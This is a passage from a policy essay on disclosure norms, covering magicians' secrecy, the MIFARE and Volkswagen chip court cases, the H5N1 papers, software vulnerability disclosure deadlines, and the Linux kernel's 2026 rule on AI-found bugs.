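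Banning Valentino did nothing to stop Fox, which belonged to no magic society. The Los Angeles Times' *Magicians Wish Fox Special Would Vanish* describes a coalition of more than 1,000 magicians that called for a boycott and organised free shows at the hour of the third broadcast. The inventor Andre Cole asked a court to keep his patented "Table of Death" off the air, but the court refused him a temporary restraining order. Blaney then founded the World Alliance of Magicians, whose members persuaded Coca-Cola, American Airlines and other large advertisers to withdraw. By his account, only three sponsors remained at the end. This was the magicians' most effective tactic, and it worked because Fox needed advertisers. Some colleagues thought the protests only publicised the programmes. The alliance folded soon after the specials ended, when magicians would not pay for it, and the series came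 back on another network in 2008.

Leaders of the coalition said that some magicians had lost work or dropped elaborate illusions. But a board member of the Magic Castle, who also disliked the specials, said attendance was as high as ever. Teller later told Sherlock that he did not think somebody learning a secret would "put anyone out of work". Sherlock, a touring magician, found no sign of widespread job losses either, though his evidence was nine interviews with leading figures, who had the least to fear from exposure. A famous performer can replace an exposed trick, but an amateur who has spent $1,000 on a single prop cannot. When a spectator hinted that he knew how an expensive trick box worked, Harry Kellar, a star of the late nineteenth century, took an axe to it and told his mechanics to build a better one.

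Online video weakened the clubs' position further. In 2024 the Las Vegas performer Murray Sawchuck posted comic clips in which his wife reveals how his tricks work. The Magic Castle suspended him, and both it and the International Brotherhood of Magicians told him he could remain a member only if he took the clips down. He resigned from both. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas magician's rates skyrocket after Magic Castle dustup* (2024), the clips had 70 million views on Facebook, and he was charging about four times his usual fee. The fee figure comes from Sawchuck, who stood to gain from publicizing it, but the clubs had little to offer him in comparison. The Magic Castle had also banned Penn & Teller in the early 1980s, over the cups and balls trick, but the academy that runs the club named them Magicians of the Year in 1996.

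Magicians' code of secrecy is hardest on people who want to belong to their societies. One Ahead's *The Magic Circle Banned This Magician* describes how Scott Perry, a Magic Circle apprentice, exposed most of a new trick's method while reviewing it on YouTube. The society suspended him for at least six months and demanded that he delete the video and write two apologies. Perry went to his local newspaper instead, then put the whole method in large text across another video. One Ahead asks why magicians were angrier with Perry, who had 1,600 subscribers, than with Oscar Owen, who had 1.1 million. Part of the reason is probably that Perry was an apprentice, so the trick's inventor had a committee to complain to.

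On this evidence, exposure hurt magicians' code of secrecy much more than their trade. The methods behind a vast number of tricks are now "only a few keystrokes away", as Kuhn put it in the University of Exeter's *Magicians don’t mind sharing the secrets behind tricks*, yet people still pay to see magicians. WKNO's *Is magic trendy again?* (2026) reports that a viral video of a magician at a birthday party set off new interest in magic that year. But exposing a trick does little harm beyond spoiling somebody's evening or making a performer's prop useless, whereas exposing how a lock or chip works may let a thief in.

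### The MIFARE Classic ruling

The MIFARE Classic is a wireless chip made by the Dutch company NXP and used in transport cards and building passes around the world, including London's Oyster card. Its security depended partly on a cipher that NXP kept secret. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, led by Bart Jacobs, showed that they could break it. Karsten Nohl, then at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues had been reverse-engineering the same cipher independently and had presented some of their results at a hackers' congress in Germany in December 2007.

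The Radboud team informed NXP and the Dutch government in March, about seven months before it planned to publish at a conference in Spain. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the paper, arguing that publication would help criminals break into secured buildings and travel without paying. In DutchNews.nl's *Dutch chipmaker sues to silence hackers* (2008), a lawyer with the Dutch academy of sciences said he had never heard of anyone trying to prevent a paper from appearing.

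On July 18, the court refused to ban publication. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* explains that a ban would have violated the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *NXP Lawsuit* (2008), a page from security researchers at the University of Virginia, reports that limits on that freedom required an "urgent and obvious threat to society". The court gave considerable weight to scientific publication in a democracy, and the Dutch parliament was then arguing about whether the government could manage large computer systems at all. The court also ruled that damage to NXP came from "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings", as quoted in Silicon Semiconductor.

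That is persuasive as far as NXP is concerned, but the transport companies and building owners who had bought the chip did not design it, and they would bear much of the cost. NXP director Fred Rausch complained in DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) that the article would appear before the company had time to take extra security measures. His concern about time was reasonable, since a software update cannot repair a chip in a passenger's wallet. But replacing cards and readers takes years, and Nohl's work made it unlikely that the secret would last that long. Transport for London had stopped issuing Oyster cards with the chip by early 2010.

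### The Volkswagen injunction

Two of the Radboud researchers, Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, were soon in court again. With a colleague, Barış Ege, they had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system used in car immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting unless they recognise a chip in the key. Volkswagen and many other manufacturers used the system. The researchers told the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper at a conference in Washington. Volkswagen learned of the paper only in the last few months before the conference.

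In June 2013, in *Volkswagen v Garcia*, the English High Court granted an interim injunction that stopped the researchers from publishing the secret algorithm before a full trial. Mr Justice Birss accepted that academic free speech was important, but he weighed it against the security of millions of cars and thought publication would make car crime easier. He was scathing about the researchers' appeal to responsible disclosure, which he thought they were using to justify a decision they had already made. Volkswagen was willing to accept a version without the algorithm, but the researchers refused because readers could not have checked the work.

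The two courts weighed similar interests but reached opposite results, and the difference was how the researchers got the secret. The Radboud team had worked out NXP's cipher by studying the product, whereas the algorithm in the Volkswagen case came from key-programming software that had been on sale online since 2009. The judge thought that the software's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and that the researchers should have realised this, so Volkswagen had a good chance of winning at trial for breach of confidence. Its case would have been much weaker if the researchers had recovered the algorithm by taking apart a chip they had bought. The length of notice does not explain the different results, since the researchers whom the English court stopped had given more notice than the Radboud team.

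This is an odd basis for protecting drivers. The danger to a parked car is the same however the researchers learned the algorithm, and thieves could buy the same software. The injunction bound three academics and their universities but not the software's customers. The judge's caution still had some justification, because the paper would have added an analysis of the system's weaknesses that the software did not contain, and owners could do little to protect their cars in the meantime. After long negotiations, the researchers published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed, so Volkswagen's injunction had delayed it by two years.

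### The H5N1 papers

The case for secrecy is strongest when hardly anyone could repeat the discovery. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might become able to spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the research, and the government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts whose recommendations are not binding.

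In December 2011 the board recommended, for the first time, that journals withhold details: *Science* and *Nature* should publish the general conclusions without the information that would let others repeat the work. Officials hoped to give the full papers to researchers with a good reason to see them. In January leading flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research, which ended up lasting a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing in full after a delay.

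The board changed its position at the end of March, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing further evidence in private. It voted unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority no longer thought the papers would immediately enable somebody to do harm, and believed the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus. Restricted sharing had also proved very hard to arrange, partly because of laws on freedom of information and on exports. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce this result. Both papers appeared within three months.

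Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which treated his manuscript as sensitive technology, before he could send the final version to *Science*. He objected but applied, and received the licence in April. A scientist with no grant, no employer and no wish to publish in a journal could have ignored the advisory board, but would still have been subject to the export rules.

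Such a scientist could not have done the original research, which required specialised training, virus samples and a high-containment laboratory. The few groups that had all of these knew one another and depended on the same funders. Withholding the details could therefore have kept them from most people for years had they still been secret, but Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers had seen the manuscripts. No maker could fix the flaw, so nobody could say when the secrecy should end. Proposals to handle weapons-related jailbreaks confidentially reflect a similar fear of catastrophe, but a person can find a jailbreak without a laboratory.

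### Which penalties work on outsiders

Expulsion, lost friendships, refused grants and rejected papers deter only finders who want something from the profession. Virologists have a great deal of power over a finder because a person outside the profession can barely do the work. Magicians have much less power, since people can perform without their approval. Perry lost an apprenticeship, and Sawchuck lost two memberships but said his bookings tripled. If people no longer need a profession's training or equipment to find its secrets, they have less reason to fear its disapproval.

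Court orders, export licences and pressure on advertisers can also work against outsiders. The English court could stop Garcia although he had never worked for a car maker, and Fox lost sponsors although it belonged to no magic society. These measures need an identifiable target with something to lose, such as a university post or advertising income, and a court can act only where the law gives it grounds. They can delay a named researcher who announces a paper months in advance, but they are of little use against someone who posts a secret anonymously or secretly uses it.

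## The case for private reports with a deadline, as computer security developed it

By the early 1990s, anyone with a computer, a copy of a program and some patience could look for flaws in it. Software makers had no society to expel these people from, much the same problem that magicians' clubs later faced with online video, so they had to bargain. Over about twenty years, makers and finders settled on a compromise in which the finder first reports the flaw privately and the maker accepts that the finder will later publish it, usually on a known date.

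### CERT/CC and Bugtraq

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers on the internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the emergency team that became CERT/CC. The team passed reports of flaws to software makers and normally said nothing in public until a fix existed.

That arrangement let the maker decide the timing, and finders complained that makers were slow to act on reports. In the essay defending Blaze's work on master keys, Schneier wrote that before publication became routine, vendors "would not bother" to spend time and money on fixes. Customers didn't know about the flaws and bought the products anyway.

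Bugtraq, a public mailing list that began in 1993, gave frustrated finders another place to report flaws. Subscribers posted flaws in full, often with working attack code, and a maker might learn of a flaw only when everyone else did. The list's defenders argued, much as Hobbs and Dodd had about locks, that criminals would learn the details anyway and that network administrators needed them too. Full disclosure got makers' attention by exposing their customers to attack before a fix was available.

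### Two policies from 2000

In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a short set of rules that any finder could attach to a report. Its second version gave a maker five working days to reply, after which a finder who had heard nothing could publish. A maker that stayed in touch could take much longer to fix the flaw.

To limit delays, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not a fix existed, starting October 9, 2000. It could publish sooner if attacks had begun, or later if the repair meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC (2000) explained that without a responsible route to publication, finders often felt they had "no choice but to make the information public" to force the maker to act. It still refused to distribute exploits, the code that attacks a flaw,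 because in its experience they harmed far more people than they helped.

The policy drew criticism for being both too slow and too fast. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told reporters that waiting for the vendor "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who did not need 45 days. But he sympathised with CERT/CC, which he thought would face complaints whatever it did. According to Government Technology, Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, attributed the new policy to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure.

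### Scott Culp's attack on "information anarchy"

A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, tried to move the custom back towards secrecy. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), he blamed the security community for helping the people who wrote five computer worms, self-spreading programs that had caused billions of dollars of damage in the past year. All five used vulnerabilities for which somebody had already published step-by-step instructions. Some reused the published code and file names.

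Culp thought those instructions did not help defenders. He argued that an administrator needs to install the patch but does not have to know how the flaw works, just as a person with a headache can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause one. He also warned that if openness always led to attacks, software makers would have to find other ways to protect customers.

Culp's proposal was narrower than the slogan suggested. He was happy for finders to announce a flaw once a patch was ready, and to describe its effects and the precautions users should take. He wanted them to leave out instructions for exploiting it, as CERT/CC already did.

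Culp's evidence about copied code shows persuasively that publication saved the worms' authors some work, but it doesn't show that anyone had published too early. By his own account, software makers had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. Few people had installed them, and a longer embargo would not have changed that.

Large companies liked Culp's essay, but nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). eWeek's editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes and noted that the company had a response centre but no "prevention center". Culp soon announced a coalition to put his ideas into practice, which Schneier (2001) described in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* as a Microsoft-led campaign to restrict the flow of information about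 vulnerabilities.

### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

In February 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake made the next attempt at a common rule. They submitted a draft called "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process" to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Under the draft, a maker would acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. The finder would allow more time if the maker was acting in good faith. Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft after members objected that the task force was not the place to regulate people's conduct, but later guidelines kept its main ideas.

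The word "responsible" also remained in use, and many finders resented it because it implied that anyone who published without the maker's consent was irresponsible, however long the maker had taken. The dispute intensified in June 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, published a flaw in Windows five days after reporting it to Microsoft. The next month, Google's security team proposed that makers should generally have no more than 60 days to fix a serious flaw. Two days later, Microsoft said it would use the term "coordinated" disclosure instead of "responsible" disclosure.

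Microsoft had not accepted a deadline. It still wanted finders to wait for the fix unless attacks were under way, when the two sides might release a warning early. But the new name was easier for finders to accept because it dropped the moral judgement and implied that the maker had duties too.

### What a 90-day deadline changes

Google Project Zero (2019) reports that for over a decade, Google's researchers let product makers choose when their flaws were made public, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products. The team now gives makers 90 days, and if users still have no fix by then, it normally publishes the technical details anyway.

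A deadline makes delay bad for the maker as well as its customers. Fixing a flaw takes engineers off other work immediately, and without a deadline the harm from waiting falls on customers, who may never learn why somebody broke into their systems. Once a date is set, the maker can expect public embarrassment if the flaw is still there when the date arrives. A fixed rule also helps the finder, because it avoids an argument over every case and makes it harder for the maker to ask for more time. A finder who might otherwise have published everything at once can wait, knowing the delay is limited.

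A deadline works only if makers believe the finder will enforce it, so Project Zero has to publish unfixed flaws now and then. By July 29, 2025, it had done so for 95 of 2,131 flaws. It had also granted ten special extensions, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in computer processors, which took 216 days.

Project Zero argues that those 95 publications did little harm. It typically publishes only one of several flaws an attack needs, and an attacker able to build the rest could usually have found another way in. This argument is plausible for the difficult flaws the team studies but much less reassuring for jailbreaks, because a published prompt may be the whole attack and takes no skill to use.

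The team has changed the details several times, usually after complaints or because fixes were slow to reach users:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2015 | A 14-day grace period for makers with a patch already scheduled; deadlines no longer fall on weekends or holidays |
| 2020 | Details wait the full 90 days by default, even if the fix comes early |
| 2021 | Details appear 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline, giving users time to install it |
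| 2025 | The team announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, but gives no technical details |

The 2015 change followed disputes in which Google had published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) recounts. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, makers fixed 1,629, or 85%, within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period. Project Zero therefore published 3% of the flaws unfixed, compared with the roughly 15% it would have published under a strict 90-day rule.

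ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* covers the 2020 change, which gave makers less reason to fear that a quick fix would bring quick publicity. The following year, Willis (2021), who manages the team, set out a rule that again tied the publication date to the date of the fix. If a maker fixes a flaw on day 20, the team now publishes the details on day 50.

The 2025 trial deals with a delay that none of these rules had addressed. A chip company may write a fix promptly, but a phone maker then has to build it into an update before any phone is safe. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". Under the trial, Project Zero publishes the affected product, its maker, and the dates of the report and the deadline, so that phone makers know to ask about a fix. Willis argues that this does not really help attackers, since everyone already assumes that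 complex software has vulnerabilities.

Announcing that a product has a flaw, without saying where, may be riskier than it used to be. The hint was of little use when finding the flaw took an expert months. It is more useful to somebody who can set an AI model to search the product overnight, although a single product can still contain a great deal of code.

The trial is still running, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists its results for 2026. As of November 3, 57 reports had been resolved, with a median fix time of 42 days. Only three of those had taken longer than 90 days, and another six reports were past their deadline and still unfixed. The trial's main purpose was to shorten the gap between a fix and a protected device, but that gap can't yet be measured for 46 of the 57 because the date the first user's device received protection is listed as "Unknown."

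Google also has a conflict of interest. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) pointed out that the company benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Another replied that half of the flaws then listed were in Google's own products. In the 2026 list, five of the six overdue reports concern Google's Android software or Pixel phones, which supports the second reader's point.

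### Whether publication speeds up patches

Project Zero's figures compare well with the old six-month waits, and it says one maker responded 40% faster over a seven-year period. But there was no comparison group, and makers were also improving their security for other reasons. The team acknowledges that some makers moved its reports ahead of those without deadlines. Part of the gain therefore came from delaying other finders' reports, and it would shrink if every report carried a deadline.

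In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws that were already public with flaws that were still private. They estimate that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies selling closed software.

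A later analysis of the group's data makes the result seem less certain. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that those disclosed publicly went unpatched for longer. Its sensible explanation is that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors hurried to fix dangerous flaws, so the raw comparison makes private reporting look more effective than it was.

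The post then adjusted for severity and other factors with a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen. It concluded that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a revised version. The 35% figure appears to be a misreading, because a positive coefficient in a Cox model means that the event, here a patch, tends to come sooner, and the post's averaged coefficient for private disclosure is positive. The results also change direction over time, with private reports getting faster patches in 2001 and slower ones in 2003. The model fitted the data poorly, so it neither confirms nor refutes the original estimate.

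These studies measure what happens after publication, but a deadline is supposed to work mostly through the threat of publication. More relevant to that threat is Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and provided useful analysis. Its 45-day deadline could be another reason, but the comparison cannot separate the deadline's effect from that of the other factors.

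*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that became public through full disclosure with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. If this finding and the earlier one are both right, immediate publication speeds up both the maker and the attacker. A private report with a deadline hurries the maker without helping the attacker, provided that the maker fixes the flaw in time and the attacker has not found it independently.

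### Bounties, standards and cheap bugs

Deadlines put pressure on makers but gave finders no particular reason to report flaws. Bug bounties gave them one by paying for reports. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its web browser in 1995, and Mozilla and Google later ran lasting programmes. Microsoft held out until 2013. By then new companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd were running bounties for other firms, and in 2016 the Pentagon invited outsiders to look for flaws in its public websites. A teenager who might once have posted a flaw on Bugtraq for recognition could now report it for a few hundred dollars and often publish it afterwards.

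International standards then turned the custom into formal procedure. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how a maker deals with outsiders, including how to receive reports and publish advisories. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the internal work of checking a report and producing a fix. Neither sets the number of days a finder should wait. The standards mattered because a security manager could now cite them when asking for staff and a budget, and a customer could ask whether a supplier followed them.

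Automated search was common long before any of this was settled. In the late 1980s Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had students feed random characters into standard Unix programs, a technique now known as fuzzing. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. In 1995 two researchers released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses, amid warnings that it would help novices attack computers. These tools made some flaws very easy to find, yet private reporting became more common afterward.

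Private reporting survived the arrival of fuzzers partly because software makers could run the tools too, and could start before the product was on sale. Fuzzers also mostly produce crashes, and someone with skill still has to work out which crashes an attacker could use. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which began in 2016, fuzzes open-source projects continuously, reports what it finds privately, and publishes after 90 days, or earlier if a fix arrives.

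Fuzzing is a good but imperfect precedent for keeping the norm. It is best at finding particular kinds of flaw, and turning a crash into a working attack took skilled work, which limited how many people could exploit what it found. AI models can now do much of that work as well.

### The defence of the norm in 2026

Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, reproduces the abstract of "Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI", an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official. She argues that frontier models can find exploitable vulnerabilities on their own at unprecedented speed, exposing decades of flaws that the industry left in products by shipping them quickly. She says disclosure can therefore no longer be "reactive or fragmented". She wants governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency teams to coordinate patching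 nationally and internationally, and to invest in automated repair, before adversaries use the same flaws.

The case for coordination is stronger than the case for any particular length of secrecy. If a flaw affects hospitals and power companies, somebody has to tell them what to patch first, whether the flaw is public or not. But sharing reports more widely risks leaks. Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties by default, partly for that reason and partly because it has seen shared embargoes slow patches.

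Governments have mostly backed the existing custom. The July 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners follows ISO/IEC 29147 and never mentions AI. It is flexible about the length of an embargo but firmer against permanent silence, advising makers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and to check that any outside bounty platform they hire does not impose one. Some bounties for AI jailbreaks have such terms.

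The guidance has no legal force of its own. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure advocates disclose.io, calls it "soft law" and points out that researchers could still be prosecuted under existing anti-hacking laws. Binding rules in the United States require civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places a similar duty on suppliers. Since September 2026 the EU act has also set reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. These are much shorter than any embargo, but they apply to reports to the authorities.

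The White House added a coordinating body, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. It is a voluntary clearing house in which open-source projects and infrastructure operators share the work of scanning for flaws, remove duplicate findings and decide which patches should go out first. It resembles part of what Hathaway asked for. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, Gold Eagle does not replace traditional disclosure programmes.

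Google has also kept the 90-day deadline for flaws found by AI. Big Sleep, a project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities, joined the 2025 transparency trial on the same terms as the human team.

Perhaps the best practical argument for keeping private reports is that repair has become the bottleneck. Luta Security, whose founder co-wrote ISO/IEC 30111, has long maintained that finding bugs was never the hardest part. It cites Anthropic's public record of flaws found by its Mythos Preview model. By May 22, 2026, the model had produced 23,019 candidates, of which people had reported 1,596 to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches, and publishing everything at once would remove the time they have.

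A deadline starts only when somebody sends a report, so it puts no pressure on anyone to deal with the other 93% of candidates. Many of those may turn out to be harmless or mistaken, and checking them takes time. If any are real, the next person to find them could exploit them.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still allows 45 days. In the same words it used in 2000, it calls this "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization to meet" and says a shorter one would not realistically help. Project Zero describes its 90 days as ambitious but achievable. Both periods mainly reflect how fast makers can work. If AI lets attackers find the same flaws in days while makers still need weeks to fix them, a shorter deadline would expose more unfixed flaws, but keeping the current one would leave users uninformed while attackers were already at work.

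## The case that a flaw found with AI should be treated as public

In May 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and every Android phone, decided that embargoes no longer helped for bugs found with AI. They told people to treat such bugs as public from the start.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, proposed the rule. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer, drafted it, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, supported it. They argued that a bug found with AI is not really secret, and that handling it in private wastes time people could spend fixing it. The second claim could be true even if the first were false.

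### The flood of reports

The kernel has a private mailing list for security reports, where a small team checks them and helps the developers responsible for the affected code. Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then perhaps ten a week over the following year. He says that increase was "only AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, roughly twenty times the original rate.

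By then most of the reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. It also began to see daily cases of two people reporting the same bug, "something that never happened before."

### The argument, premise by premise

Torvalds disliked embargoes long before AI could find bugs. In *Linux 2.6.25.10*, Torvalds (2008) wrote "I don't think they work" and explained that he wanted to fix things as soon as possible. In 2026 he still called the case for responsible disclosure "mostly a fiction in the first place". AI gave him a new argument for this view, whereas Tarreau and Kroah-Hartman argued mainly from what they had seen on the list in recent weeks.

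The first premise is that other people can find the same bug with the same tools. Torvalds argued in a May 6 message that a bug found with "more or less standard AI tools" is "pretty much by definition" not secret. He excluded discoveries that needed special hardware or the resources of a state. Tarreau (2026) answers the message point by point in *Documentation*.

Tarreau tried this himself by asking a model running on his own computer to search all of the kernel's networking code for a certain class of bug. He reports that, without any hint from him, it found one that somebody had recently published. This was a single trial, and naming the class of bug narrowed the search. Still, it suggests that an attacker may not need an account with an AI company, which might notice what the attacker was doing.

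Kroah-Hartman also argued, in a remark Tarreau quoted in a reply, that AI companies feed their models' output back into training, which makes a finding "totally public". This reason is much weaker. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, had raised the same worry in April on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) asked how long this took. Colleagues told him that new data needed about six months to reach a public model, twice the longest embargo his projects allow, and that some business licences promise not to train on customers' prompts at all.

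The second premise is that duplicate reports show other people do find the same bugs. GamingOnLinux's *linux head says ai tools are great* (2026) reprints Torvalds's May 17 announcement, in which he blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools" for making the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tarreau had seen up to three reports of one bug within two days. In the week before May 8, the team received about one duplicate a day.

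One duplicate a day among five to ten reports means that perhaps 10% to 20% of reports repeated another. Most bugs apparently reached the team only once, at least in the short run. But this count leaves out anyone who found a bug and told nobody, and attackers have no reason to report what they find. The duplicates are good evidence that rediscovery had become common, though they are fairly weak evidence that it happened to most bugs.

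The third premise is that secrecy slows repair. Torvalds pointed out that people who report privately cannot see each other's reports, so they send more duplicates, and developers spend their time forwarding messages or explaining that the bug was fixed a month ago. Private repairs may also be worse. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explains that a fix posted in public goes through automated tests in several parts of the kernel, and an automated reviewer called Sashiko also checks it. A fix sent privately skips those checks and ends up on the public lists anyway.

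If all three premises hold, an embargo has drawbacks and almost no benefit. Tarreau (2026) wrote in the oss-security thread that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem while the developers wait.

The third premise is strong for Linux because anybody can read the code and propose a repair. It doesn't apply to a closed AI model like ChatGPT. Posting a jailbreak brings no outside repairs, since only OpenAI can change the model or its filters. The first two premises could still hold for a closed model, but they would show only that secrecy does little good, not that publicity helps.

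Linux also had less to give up than most makers. Its developers would normally delay a finished fix for a bug that stayed private by no more than seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so a project that drops a 90-day embargo is making a much bigger change.

### The rule and what it holds back

Tarreau proposed the wording on May 8, and Kroah-Hartman approved it the next morning with "Looks good to me", according to Tarreau's reply. Corbet accepted the changes for the kernel's documentation project on May 12 (Corbet, 2026, *Documentation*).

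The adopted text of *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires anyone who "resorted to AI assistance to identify a bug" to "treat it as public", even if they have good reasons to think nobody else knows about it. It bases this rule on the security team's experience that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

The next sentence is just as important: "do not publicly share a reproducer, as this could cause unintended harm". The finder should mention only that a reproducer exists, and the maintainers may then ask for it privately. News reports often left this out. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* said that AI-found bugs must go to maintainers as public disclosures and that reports must include a verified reproducer. Someone following that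 summary could easily have posted working attack code publicly.

The rule changed less than the headlines suggested. The kernel's guidance already let people report a bug publicly if a widely available scanning tool had found it and anyone could repeat the scan. Tarreau's change added AI tools to that exception and required such bugs to be treated as public.

The rule covers any bug identified with AI assistance, though, which is broader than the "mostly automated" discovery with ordinary tools that Torvalds had in mind. It arguably applies even to an expert who spends a month on a subtle flaw and asks a model to check one step. The rule also depends on honesty, because a finder who wants an embargo can leave out that AI was involved.

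Tarreau had planned from the start to revise the text in small steps. A September 2026 version, also in the Linux kernel documentation, added instructions for AI assistants. Under these instructions, the assistant should write a fix and address it to the maintainers and a public list, but address the report and reproducer only to the maintainers. Elsewhere, the same version was still written on the assumption that the report itself would go to a public list.

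A rewrite in November, for Linux 7.4, settled the matter. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, Tarreau explained that earlier edits had left some topics "in a somewhat inconsistent way at different places". The division now differs noticeably from the one in May:

| For a bug found with AI | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Public list | Maintainers only |
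| Fix | Public | Public, with a description of the bug |
| Reproducer | Private, if maintainers ask for it | Private, sent with the report |

The public description leaves out how to exploit the bug, and the private report points to the public fix so maintainers can match the two. The developers kept the original reasoning but put it more bluntly, writing that "Keeping it private would protect nobody". They also promised that people who follow the procedure "will never be blamed for it". In practice, the rule is now closer to very fast repair than to full disclosure, because the public sees a patch first.

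People can still report other bugs privately. The security list is for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, but people who are unsure whether a bug qualifies should still report it privately. According to Rudra, an issue can usually stay private for up to seven days. The team is likely to drop a report if the reporter doesn't answer questions within seven days.

### Publicity, skill and luck

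Joshua Peisach raised the most direct objection when he joined the kernel discussion on May 8. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, accepted that in theory anyone could find such a bug, but said this was always true of bugs in open-source code, and somebody still had to look. He argued that announcing the bug brings it to the attention of a broad audience when "relatively few people knew about" it before. He called it "a needle in a haystack" and asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains only a finite number of bugs.

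Tarreau replied that circumstances had changed within the past month. He cited the daily duplicates and his own test, and argued that if a language model had found a bug, somebody else was very likely to find it the same way and might already be exploiting it. Holding back reproducers would slow down "script kiddies", the unskilled attackers who he thought did the most damage. He said criminals were "probably already playing with it". On whether to make the rule temporary, he said the developers revised the document regularly and could change it again.

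The weakest part of this reply is the step from "can be found" to "somebody is probably using it." Even a bug that a model can find may take many searches, and Tarreau had evidence about honest reporters but offered none about criminals.

Peisach is right if only one person has found the bug and Tarreau is right if several have, but the finder usually can't tell. A fix makes the choice easier, because publishing a little-known bug with its fix exposes users for less time than publishing the bug alone. The November procedure therefore answers Peisach's objection better than the May rule did, although users remain exposed until they install the update.

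Tarreau himself told Torvalds that the first premise was "only 99.9% true". He knew from using AI tools that "interactions with the tools count a lot" and that luck counted even more. If a reporter had worked so hard with a model that "the user helped the LLM and not the opposite", the bug could still be secret. He suggested an exception for reporters who were fairly confident that nobody had repeated their work, but couldn't think how to phrase it. He also feared that it would be useless, because most reporters believed they had done something exceptional, "or they all do the same exceptional thing".

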